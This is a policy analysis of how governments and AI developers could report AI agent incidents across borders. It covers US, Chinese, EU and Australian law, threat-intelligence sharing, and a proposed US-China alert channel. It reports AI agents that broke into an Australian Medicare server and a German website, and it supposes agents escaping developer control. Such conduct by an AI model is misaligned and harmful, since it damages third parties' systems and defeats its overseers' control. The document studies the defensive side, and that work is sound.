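SB 53 would not have covered the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, and the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer, but this agent got round the Australian server's controls and did not deceive OpenAI. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have reported to California's emergency services office, which normally handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. That office may pass reports to the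 governor, the state legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

New York's law would probably have made no difference either, even if it had been in force, because its definition of an incident is so similar. With a broader definition, its shorter deadline of 72 hours from 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email, though the report would have gone to an office in New York.

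The European rules come closest to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. The Medicare breach was arguably a cyber security breach, and the five-day deadline for reporting one, counted from 12 August, would have been 17 August. But OpenAI could reply that the breach wasn't "serious", since Albanese called its direct effects minor. It could also argue that the Act regulates models on the European market, and that this was an unreleased research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found the code similarly hard to apply to the German website. Any report would have gone to Brussels. The Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement, but doesn't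 oblige it to warn them.

China's deadlines are the shortest by far, but they mostly bind the organisation whose network suffers the incident. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server, the ministry would have had to report it only if the damage was large enough and the ministry noticed the intrusion, which Services Australia didn't. The measures also don't apply outside China, so they wouldn't require a Chinese developer whose agent damaged only an Australian network to report it to Beijing. The developer wouldn't have to report it to Canberra either.

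None of the four rules would have guaranteed Australia a warning. They are meant to protect the public or networks of the governments that made them, so a developer can comply fully with the law at home without telling a foreign victim. OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Medicare incident to anyone. If an agent that had escaped OpenAI's control caused deaths by disabling a hospital in Shanghai, OpenAI would have to tell California, but the Chinese government might learn of the cause from the news.

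### Whom the developer should tell

Australia's answer is to make developers notify it directly. This is the fastest way to get the information to the people who can fix the vulnerability, and it keeps the developer's home government out of the exchange. OpenAI's email described a way into an Australian government server. If OpenAI had sent it to the US government first, American intelligence agencies could have learned of the weakness before Australia did. A close ally may not mind that very much, but the Chinese government would find it unacceptable if the server were Chinese.

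However, Australia can impose such a duty only on companies that want something from it. It has some leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have customers there and are partners in planned data centres that still need approval. China has almost no leverage over them because neither offers its models there. Washington may also resist, since the Trump administration has already denounced other Australian rules for technology companies as censorship and could treat fines on OpenAI the same way.

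Companies can fairly object that dozens of governments might each set their own definition, form and deadline, so the staff who understand an incident would have to fill in paperwork during its first days. A shared standard would solve most of this, which is presumably why Australia wants one. Developers also fear that a foreign prosecutor will treat their report as an admission of guilt. Limited use protection would help in Australia, but few American lawyers would trust a similar promise from a Chinese ministry.

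Alternatively, the developer could report to its own government, which would then inform the harmed state. A home government can require reports from every developer on its territory, including those with no business abroad, and one law could cover incidents in every country. It also knows whom to call in the harmed state, and officials there would take its message more seriously than an unexpected email from a developer, which might be a trick.

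But each extra office adds delay, and the news took nine days to travel within the Australian government. The home government might also hold a report back to protect a leading company, avoid a quarrel during trade talks, or use the weakness for spying. The harmed state couldn't tell whether this had happened. The route doesn't yet exist in the United States, because no federal law requires developers to report such incidents.

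The two routes are easier to reconcile than they look, because one government can impose the duty to report while another receives the report. American law could require OpenAI to directly notify the owner of a damaged system and the national cyber response team in the affected country, with a copy to the US government. Chinese law could require the same of DeepSeek. Most countries, including China and Australia, have such a team, so a notice needn't depend on somebody checking a public inbox. Each government would enforce the duty against its own companies without having to submit them to the other's courts.

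The notice could be short. It would state when and how the agent entered, from which network addresses, what it touched, and what the developer still doesn't know. It needn't describe the model or how OpenAI trained it. In the Medicare case, Australia would have had this information by mid-August under a 72-hour limit.

Congress would still find it hard to order American companies to tell the Chinese government about security holes in its servers. American agencies might want to exploit those holes, and Chinese officials might present any accident as an attack. The US government would probably insist on a right to delay some notices, and China would want the same right. An unlimited right would bring back all the problems of the home-government route. A delay of a day or two would do much less harm if the reasons were written down and an independent official could review them later. Each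 government would also have to trust the other to enforce the duty on its own companies, and could check this only when it discovered an unreported intrusion.

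## Sharing threat information between rival countries

In early September 2026 the US government was considering asking American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and to share information to help prevent AI-linked cyber attacks. Reuters' account of the proposal, in The Korea Times, relies on one anonymous source. Self-policing means each developer watches its own service and stops the attackers it finds there, which the large American developers already do. Sharing information between the two countries would be new, since there is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic regularly exchanges threat intelligence with DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

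Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who co-chairs the unofficial dialogue, proposed a more specific version. He suggested monitoring AI agents in real time, within a joint framework for preventing attacks, according to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia article. TNW says he was acting on his own account, but Reuters' source said he was sounding out Chinese contacts on American proposals, so his listeners may not have known whose idea it was. Nobody has published which agents Mundie wanted to monitor, who would do it or where the alerts would go. If both countries saw the same live data, his plan would have all the problems of joint monitoring. If each developer watched its own agents and passed on confirmed cases, the plan would hardly differ from the proposal Reuters described.

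The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called self-policing "insufficient to the moment" and proposed that the two governments discuss slowing AI development instead. The criticism is fair if self-policing is meant to be the whole of safety policy, but a warning about a criminal gang would help a hospital whether or not AI development slowed.

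An exchange of threat information is worthwhile only if the two countries face some of the same attackers and their developers know different things about those attackers. The developers must also be able to remove details that would reveal their methods, and be independent enough of their governments to deliver the information. The receiver must use it for defence.

### The same attackers

In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argues that terrorists and criminals could use AI to attack either country. He doesn't give an example of a group that has attacked both, but there is one from ordinary cybercrime. In late 2023, the ransomware gang LockBit hit Boeing and the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, within a few weeks. Runaway AI agents could also harm victims in either country.

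Attackers can also move between the two countries' models. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for when a criminal whose requests one model refuses looks for a less restrictive one. A gang that Anthropic bans could be using DeepSeek's online service the next day, and DeepSeek would find them much faster if it knew what Anthropic had seen.

However, each government regards the other as an attacker. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* describes state-sponsored Iranian and Chinese hackers using AI to launch many more attacks, including on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Trump told reporters in May that he had raised cyber security with Xi, and that Xi had talked about American attacks in China.

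The two governments may not be equally worried. A person familiar with the talks told Nikkei that Chinese leaders seemed "overly confident" in their internet firewall. The firewall blocks foreign websites, but it would do little against an agent running on a server inside China.

The usual reply is to limit the exchange to attackers who don't work for a state. Chan proposes this in *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of an exchange of essays with Chinese members of the unofficial dialogue. One of them, Qi Haotian, agrees that both countries have an interest in it but warns that state and non-state activity overlap. For example, a contractor that hacks for a security ministry may also steal for profit. The premise is sound for ransomware gangs and runaway agents but not for espionage, which accounts for many of the cases that American companies have published about China.

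### What each side's developers know

The two countries' developers see different users. DeepSeek's staff would probably also be better at recognising Chinese criminal slang, or payment accounts that Chinese fraudsters often use.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a popular example of what the United States and China can offer each other. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, recounts that the company first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying real attack commands from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Sherman reasonably concludes that banning Chinese models would have deprived an American victim of a useful tool. But Hugging Face needed no agreement between governments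 to use the model. The episode is evidence that Chinese technology can help American defenders, but not that Chinese developers have information about attackers that Americans lack.

Critics expect the exchange to be lopsided. Chinese developers release many of their models for download, so they have no logs for much of the misuse of those models. One analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said Beijing had used the AI talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

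Rival countries could limit what they stand to lose by starting with a small exchange. Each side could hand over five closed criminal cases, check whether the cases it received were new and useful, and stop if they weren't. Qi recommends such limited, separate steps because they build working relationships at little risk to either side. Trading case for case would still penalise a developer that truly had nothing to report, so it suits a trial better than a permanent arrangement.

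### Removing what gives away methods

In the interview with Hass, Chan suggests exchanging examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, suspected aims and categories of attacker. The list in his earlier essay also included the individuals or groups possibly involved. The shorter list would be easier for both governments to accept, but sharing even this information can reveal how a developer catches attackers.

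If Anthropic shared ten prompts that its detector had flagged, a hostile receiver could reword them until one got through, and would then know roughly where the detector fails. Gaps in a warning are informative too. If a gang has five accounts and the warning lists three, anyone in contact with the gang learns that the other two are still safe to use. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University makes the related point in *MAD problem* that it is hard to separate the data used to monitor AI safety from information that matters for developing AI.

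Developers can reduce these risks by describing prompts instead of quoting them, and by closing the attacker's accounts before they send a warning. The attacker can already tell from the closure that somebody noticed, so a warning sent afterwards reveals less. The two sides could also agree in advance on how detailed warnings should be. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) discusses a precedent, the Open Skies Treaty. Its members let one another fly over their territory with cameras and other sensors, but limit the sensors to an agreed resolution. A warning could similarly give the week of an attack but not the minute, and the victim's industry but not its name.

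Sometimes two developers only need to know whether they have seen the same network address. They could exchange coded fingerprints of the addresses, but a simple fingerprint hides almost nothing. The older type of internet address, which is still very common, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the receiver could compute the fingerprint of every one and look up the matches.

A technique called private set intersection works better. OpenAI would scramble its list of addresses with a secret key and send it to DeepSeek, which would scramble it again with its own key. DeepSeek would do the same with its list, and OpenAI would add the second scrambling. The order of scrambling does not affect the result, so an address on both lists ends up as the same value. Neither company can read the rest of the other's list. A dishonest participant could still add guesses to its own list to find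 out what the other was watching, so the companies would have to limit how many addresses each could submit. With such precautions, developers can remove most of the revealing details from indicators and general descriptions. This is much harder for a conversation or a detection method, where the revealing details are also the useful ones.

### What the receiver does with it

American suspicions of China are well known. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments and that its military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

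Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing. She favours the talks partly because, without them, Washington would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A Chinese developer might reasonably wonder whether the NSA would also see any details of a weakness it sent to Anthropic.

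Neither side can convincingly promise that its spies will ignore what they receive, but some information is worth sending even to a receiver that will misuse it. Suppose a warning about a gang is worth $10 million to the sender, because the receiver may arrest people who also attack the sender's companies. If misuse would cost the sender $5 million, the sender gains even if the receiver misuses the warning. If a report of an unpatched flaw is also worth $10 million but misuse would cost $500 million, sending it makes sense only if the chance of misuse is below 2 per cent. These figures are invented and leave out any wish to keep the rival weak, but they show why Chan can argue that cooperation doesn't require broad trust, and why his argument applies only to some items.

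### Developers and their governments

A Chinese developer has little power to refuse its government, and American officials doubt that it would want to. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

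American developers are more independent, but they also depend on their government. Chatham House notes that a directive of 5 June told federal agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV argued that Washington must first prove that any rules bind its own companies, and suggested outside audits of firms such as Anthropic. The companies may also disagree among themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Nikkei that the leading American developers take a harder line on China than the rest of the industry.

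A developer needs permission to send a warning, but it may not need to be independent of its government. If Beijing and Washington agreed beforehand on which items companies could send, DeepSeek could send them without defying anybody. Companies could then run the exchange themselves. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft for an American-led scheme called SAFE, in which members would report incidents such as an agent exploiting somebody else's system without authorisation. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". An exchange with Chinese members could adopt the same rule, although a Chinese agency could influence a Chinese company without a formal vote.

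Even if a government let its developers share threat information with a rival country, it could tell them to leave out cases that embarrassed it, and the rival would rarely find out. The exchange would therefore provide extra warnings, but neither country could treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety.

### From warnings to unpatched flaws

The table ranks six items from least to most sensitive, using the invented gang that attacked hospital-billing companies.

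| Item | Example | What a hostile receiver could do | Reasonable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a criminal group | A gang is extorting hospital-billing companies | Very little | Send routinely |
| Attacker habits | The gang claims to be doing an authorised audit and logs in on Friday evenings | Advise the gang to change its routine | Send after closing the accounts |
| Indicators | A network address and the fingerprint of a program | Tip off the gang, or find a hacked machine behind the address | Send quickly, after checking who owns the address |
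| Account data | The user's name, payments and conversations | Pursue a critic, or blackmail the owner of a stolen account | Release only for a specific crime, through legal channels |
| Detection methods | The signals that made the developer's software flag the account | Teach its own hackers to avoid them | Keep secret, apart from general research |
| Unpatched flaws | A weakness in the remote-login software | Break into every system that runs it | Tell only the software's maker until a fix exists |

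It is debatable whether sharing attackers' habits is riskier than sharing indicators such as IP addresses. A single address goes out of date quickly, while a detailed account of an attacker's habits may reveal months of investigation. But attackers often work through other people's hacked machines, so an address can lead a hostile receiver to an innocent company with weak security. A short description of habits doesn't carry that risk.

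Sharing account data is a much bigger step than sharing indicators, because the first three items are mostly about the attack while account data is about a person, and the two countries disagree about what counts as a crime. Chinese police could call a dissident who runs a banned news site a cyber criminal. American developers would need to know what the person had done before handing over any records, and they should refuse if the offence was political.

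Bucknall and colleagues examined the related problem of joint research on AI safety and identified four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure or model evaluations.

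Protocols do well in the paper's analysis because they mostly record what both sides already know. The paper counts incident standards as protocols, meaning a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who receives what information. Live threat intelligence is different, because a warning is useful only if it contains something the receiver doesn't know. The two countries could therefore agree on a format for warnings long before they agreed on how much to include in them. A shared format would still be useful, since a Chinese analyst who receives an alert shouldn't have to guess whether "high confidence" means 70 or 95 per cent.

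Chinese experts have proposed a similar starting point but would go further. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers misuse by non-state groups the most promising area for early cooperation. She also wants the two governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. That could mean sending a general notice that a model is unsafe or sharing the technical details needed to exploit it. Those details belong at the bottom of the table.

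Her article also shows how a flaw report can be used for political attack. China's national vulnerability database announced that Anthropic's Claude had a "backdoor", and Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. A backdoor is normally a hidden way in that somebody left on purpose, so the word implies bad faith by the developer. An agreed form for flaw reports could separate the description of a weakness from any claim about who put it there.

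### When the attacker works for the receiving state

Suppose Anthropic finds that someone is using Claude to break into logistics companies in Japan and the United States. It drafts a warning for its Chinese counterparts, but an investigator then finds signs that the operators work for China's security ministry. The case is realistic, since Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. DeepSeek could face the same problem if it discovered an American intelligence operation.

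If Anthropic sends the warning, the ministry learns which habits gave its people away. But the operators will know that they have lost their accounts even without a warning, and if Anthropic normally warns China about every criminal it bans, the ministry may infer that Anthropic has recognised them as spies.

Anthropic could try to make its silence harder to interpret by also withholding some criminal cases at random. Suppose it bans 100 Chinese state operations, recognising 50 and mistaking the other 50 for crime. Without random withholding, it is silent only about the 50 it recognised, so the ministry can be certain that silence means recognition. If Anthropic withholds a third of the cases it considers criminal, it is also silent about roughly 17 of the others, and silence then means recognition about 75 per cent of the time (50 out of 67). Anthropic would have given up a third of its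 useful warnings to create fairly little doubt.

It seems better to accept that silence reveals something. The ministry would learn that Anthropic recognised the operation but not how, so silence would reveal less than the warning. The agreement could openly state that developers won't report suspected state operations through the exchange. Neither government would then have to accuse the other each time a developer stayed silent, and both could still make formal accusations separately.

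Whatever Anthropic decides about China, it should still warn the affected logistics companies directly and inform its own government. A Chinese victim would be the most awkward case, because Chinese law might require it to report the attack, and the report could reach the ministry that ordered the operation. Anthropic could tell such a victim only what it needs to secure its systems, such as which stolen password to change, without explaining how it identified the intruders.

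Attribution may also be wrong. A contractor could be robbing the companies in his spare time, and officials in Beijing might want to know. If the evidence is weak, Anthropic could warn only that somebody is attacking logistics companies, without sharing technical indicators or the attacker's habits. That would let an honest government start asking questions while revealing little that a dishonest one could use.

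### A flaw in software that both countries run

If an American developer's model found a serious flaw in an open-source program that banks and hospitals use in both countries, the developer would normally tell the program's maintainers privately, let them write a fix, and publish the details afterwards. An Alibaba engineer did much the same with Log4j in 2021, and his company lost a government partnership over it.

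Any government that hears about the flaw before the fix exists can use it for spying. China's industry ministry already receives some reports that early, as does the American clearinghouse, which the NSA helps with. If the developer warned only the American government, Chinese hospitals would be exposed to American spies as well as to criminals. If it warned both governments at once, each could attack the other's hospitals until the fix was ready. The maintainers are therefore the right people to tell first, which requires no special agreement between the two governments.

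The United States and China could cooperate once a fix for a flaw in open-source software exists. Open-source code is public, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find out what the maintainers repaired, and AI makes this faster. Hospitals then have to install the fix before somebody builds an attack. In 2022, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, announced an important update a week in advance without explaining the flaw, which gave users time to prepare. The two countries could pass such announcements to their hospitals and banks at the same time, so that both have staff ready on the day of the release.

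Even an announcement helps attackers, because it tells them which program to examine. A week's notice may be too long if an AI system can search the code in a few hours. Maintainers could shorten the notice to a day, or say only that a widely used program will need an update.

It is harder to get rival countries to share flaws in software that only one of them uses. An American AI developer that finds a flaw in a Chinese hospital program gains little by reporting it, and American intelligence agencies might prefer that it didn't. The developer still has good reason to tell the program's maker, since criminals could find the same flaw and put patients at risk.

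### The refused request for Mythos

Chinese defenders could look for more of these flaws themselves if they had the strongest American models. *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's summary of a New York Times article, reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff in April at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment. The representative wanted Anthropic to change its policy so that China could use Mythos, a model the company had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Semafor's shorter summary of the same article, published in May, said that Anthropic had refused to give Beijing access, which makes the request sound more official than it was.

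The White House's National Security Council was alarmed to hear about the conversation. Some officials believed Beijing was trying every available route to the most advanced American AI. They may have been right, since think tanks often test ideas for governments at such meetings, but the published account doesn't establish that anyone in Beijing ordered the approach.

China had a legitimate reason to want access to the model. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* mentions concern that criminals could use the technology to break into Chinese software and financial systems. Anthropic had given selected companies and agencies early access so they could repair their own systems, but had not included China. Its refusal was still sensible, because the same model could find flaws in American systems and Anthropic would have had no reliable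 way to confine Chinese users to defence.

Without sharing Mythos itself, Anthropic could still run the model on programs that Chinese hospitals use and report the flaws to the programs' makers. The makers would have to inform the Chinese ministry, but flaws in those programs mostly endanger people in China. The offer would also be an easy way to find out whether Beijing wanted protection or the model itself. It may become less valuable over time, because Chinese companies had announced what they called Mythos-like products by September.

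### Legal bars

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. DeepSeek would therefore need approval to answer an FBI request for such data. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of a business licence.

The ban doesn't directly cover a message from DeepSeek to OpenAI, but other provisions might. Companies need a government security assessment before they export "important data", a category that depends on how much harm a leak could do to national security, the economy or the public. A record of attacks on Chinese power companies could easily qualify. A separate law on personal information restricts the export of account data, and the rule on software flaws prohibits companies from giving unpublished details to most foreigners.

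American law is more permissive about indicators. Export controls cover some technology for building hacking tools, but they exempt information exchanged to report a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. Published information is generally outside the controls, so an American developer can post a warning about a gang on its website, where Chinese companies can read it.

Private exchanges with particular companies are riskier. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and it has included Z.ai since January 2025. A network address alone probably isn't "technology" in the legal sense, but cautious lawyers may not want to rely on that. In 2019 FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyber attacks, suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export rules, although nobody had accused the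 association of helping China build anything. Huawei's security staff lost access to a forum where defenders warn one another.

The 2015 Act that legally protects American companies when they share threat indicators doesn't cover sharing with foreign governments. OpenAI might therefore be protected if it sends a list of indicators to a private Chinese developer, but not if it sends the same list to a Chinese regulator. Any conversations OpenAI included would raise the usual privacy problems.

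The rules can also change suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). The order covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone the next day, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) lists fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons. The order concerned models, not threat intelligence, but a company that has been through it will hesitate to send technical material to China on the basis of a lawyer's opinion.

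The two governments could remove much of this uncertainty without a treaty. The Commerce Department could publish a general licence for sharing warnings, habits and indicators, including with companies on the Entity List. China's cyberspace regulator could state that the same information is not "important data" when it concerns criminals or runaway agents. A developer's security team could then send a warning the same day without asking its lawyers. Either government could withdraw its permission if the exchange went badly.

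## An alert channel between governments

An alert channel is an agreed line, with named contacts at both ends, that one government uses to warn another of a serious incident. Letting companies warn each other wouldn't help much if hospitals in one country were breaking down and officials there suspected the other country's armed forces, because only a government can answer that suspicion.

Officials schedule a dialogue in advance, but a warning has to go out whenever an incident happens. Governments can open an alert line without a treaty, which would bind them to do or refrain from something. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Scott Bessent proposed the channel in New York on 20 September, he presented it as a means of communication, not as anything resembling a treaty.

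Defence officials use a military hotline to discuss the movements and intentions of armed forces. The United States and China are slowly arranging one separately. At the start of November 2025, their defence ministers agreed to set up military channels (Pritchett, 2025). Almost eleven months later, the two militaries were still promising to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

Governments could report AI incidents on either the civilian or the military line. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated military hotline for them because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. A hospital breakdown would first be reported on the civilian line, but once somebody suspects an attack, the same facts have to reach the generals.

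### What the September texts leave open

Each government wrote one sentence about the channel. In the American text, quoted by The Korea Times, the two countries "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel, so the channel was still a plan. The Chinese list, as China's foreign ministry published it, uses "AI incidents" instead of "SI incidents".

A shorter Chinese report, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses the phrase "AI-related incidents". That could be much broader, covering even a burglary planned with a chatbot, where no AI system went wrong. The phrase is probably a loose translation, but the officials who answer the line will still need one definition in both languages. Stan noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House had not supplied a definition.

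American officials have described the threshold for an alert in two ways. In New York, Bessent proposed warnings about incidents serious enough to count as national security events. By November he was talking about a "serious incident" involving the sender's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary includes neither description.

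Limiting the channel to the sender's own models would leave out some of its best uses. A government whose hospitals were under attack could not use it to ask whether the agents came from the other country. The channel also would not cover a criminal group running a downloaded model in a third country. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* gave a broader interpretation of the original proposal, suggesting that it could include warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world.

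Nobody has announced who will staff the line. On speed, Bessent has said only that notice should be swift, not whether the notice period begins when the developer discovers the incident or when its government does. In Australia's Medicare case, those two moments could have been weeks apart.

The texts also leave out what the receiver should do in return. It should at least acknowledge the message, pass it to the people whose systems are at risk, and tell the sender whether the intrusion has stopped. The sender needs to know whether it has stopped because its developer may have shut down only some of the agents. The receiver should also promise not to use the details for an attack of its own, though the sender could hardly check this.

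By 5 December, ten weeks after the summit, neither government had publicly answered any of these questions.

### Thresholds and incident classes

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the channel only requires the two countries to acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He recommended designated contacts, emergency procedures and rules for classifying incidents, which would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

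Classification is the hardest of these to agree on. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries share no criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no understanding of how to respond. One side could then mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A national security threshold would probably have excluded most of the incidents known from 2026. The takeover of the German programmers' website clearly falls below it. The Medicare breach might too, yet Australia badly wanted to know about it. A sender also can't judge the threat to another country's security very well, because it doesn't know what else runs on the server its agents entered or which patients depend on that server.

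A better threshold would use facts that the sender can establish in the first few hours: whether the agents entered a system in the other country without permission, whether they are still active, and what kind of organisation owns the system. Jiang's list of sectors that need protection (energy, finance and healthcare) would be a reasonable start for the third. A scheme built on these facts might look like this.

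| Class | Example | First notice |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Agents, or programs they left behind, are still active in a hospital, power company, bank or military network | A telephone call within an hour, then a written message |
| Serious | Agents entered a government server but have stopped | A written message within a day |
| Routine | An agent got round a block on a public website and did no lasting harm | A monthly list |

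The number of alerts under a low threshold looks manageable at present, although the usual objection is that trivial messages would bury the important ones. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. If ten developers each produced that many in a year, the two governments together would handle fewer than four a week, and most of those wouldn't concern the other country. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so the true number is higher, and it will probably grow as companies run more agents. But governments could raise the threshold later, and a channel that carries a few routine messages every month is less likely to fail in an emergency.

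### Who answers the line

The people on duty must understand an alert and have permission to act on it. In both countries, the people who can evaluate AI models often lack the authority to act, and powerful agencies often don't have the expertise. Asia Society, a New York organisation that promotes ties between the United States and Asia, calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

Asia Society divides the American work into technical evaluation, national security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval, and finds no agency that does all five. The Commerce Department's testing centre knows the models best but can't give orders. The NSA has both power and technical skill, but as a spy agency it is an awkward choice for early talks with Beijing. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his department has rarely dealt with AI, and he has only a small staff to coordinate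 everyone else.

In China, the internet regulator, the police, the security ministry, the armed forces and the ministries of industry, science and foreign affairs all have some claim to the subject. According to Asia Society, Beijing still has no body with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Even if the United States sent its best technical people, it isn't clear whom they would talk to.

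The main historical example in Asia Society's paper is the Geneva round of 2024, which diplomats and White House staff led. The paper attributes the collapse of that dialogue chiefly to the lack of people with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. That may be part of the reason, but a new American president might well have dropped his predecessor's dialogue whoever had attended. The government can also combine expertise and authority when it decides to. Since April 2024, the US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting.

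The gap should be easier to close for an alert line than for talks about testing standards. A duty officer has to recognise that a message is urgent, reach an engineer who can read the technical part, and send a first warning without waiting for several departments to meet, but she doesn't have to evaluate a model. Each government could therefore name a technical contact and a political contact, with deputies for nights and holidays. The technical contact would have standing permission to send an urgent notice, and the political contact would handle what followed.

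Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the channel is within easy reach but doubts that the governments will use it effectively. As The Straits Times notes, the channel would also leave out the private sector, including AI developers. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, explains why this is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. Governments own their missiles and can report on them directly, but private companies hold the facts about AI agents, and US law mostly lets them decide whether to share them. She concludes that a channel is pointless unless the companies are regulated.

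The channel would have some use, since companies do report some incidents voluntarily and a government under attack could use it to ask questions. But a government can only pass on what it has heard. Each frontier developer could partly fix this by giving its own government the phone number of an on-call engineer. OpenAI might agree, since in September it publicly urged governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for vulnerabilities and threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

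### The record of earlier lines

American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government called the bombing a targeting mistake. According to The Straits Times, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. A direct line had connected the two presidents since the previous year, but China's Jiang Zemin refused to speak to Bill Clinton for about a week.

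Chinese officials have not always taken American calls during a crisis. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to find an official who would return his calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had already suspended several military contacts in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) described how Biden and Xi restored those contacts at a summit in 2023, which required no new equipment.

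These failures were mainly due to a lack of will, although in 2001 a lack of authority probably mattered too. A Chinese official who answers a call before the leadership has settled its position risks saying the wrong thing. Chinese officers have also long suspected that crisis lines make American patrols near their coast safer and therefore more frequent.

A government has a much stronger incentive to answer an AI alert than to take calls like these, at least while relations are good enough that it believes the message. In 1999 the American side wanted to explain and apologise, and Jiang lost little by making it wait. But an official who ignores a warning about a program spreading through Chinese hospitals leaves Chinese patients in danger.

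In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three links between the United States and Russia for cyber incidents. One connected the technical teams that respond to attacks, another used the existing nuclear risk centres, and the third was a telephone line between senior security officials. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the White House used the nuclear centres' link to warn Moscow against interfering. Russia received the message but continued to deny that it had interfered.

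The equipment worked, but Moscow did not want to do what the message asked. US officials later said they had seen no tampering with the voting itself, though nobody can show that the warning was the reason. The case also provides little evidence about how the channel would work in an accident, because the United States was accusing Russia of something it had done on purpose, and a telephone line cannot make a state admit to its own operation.

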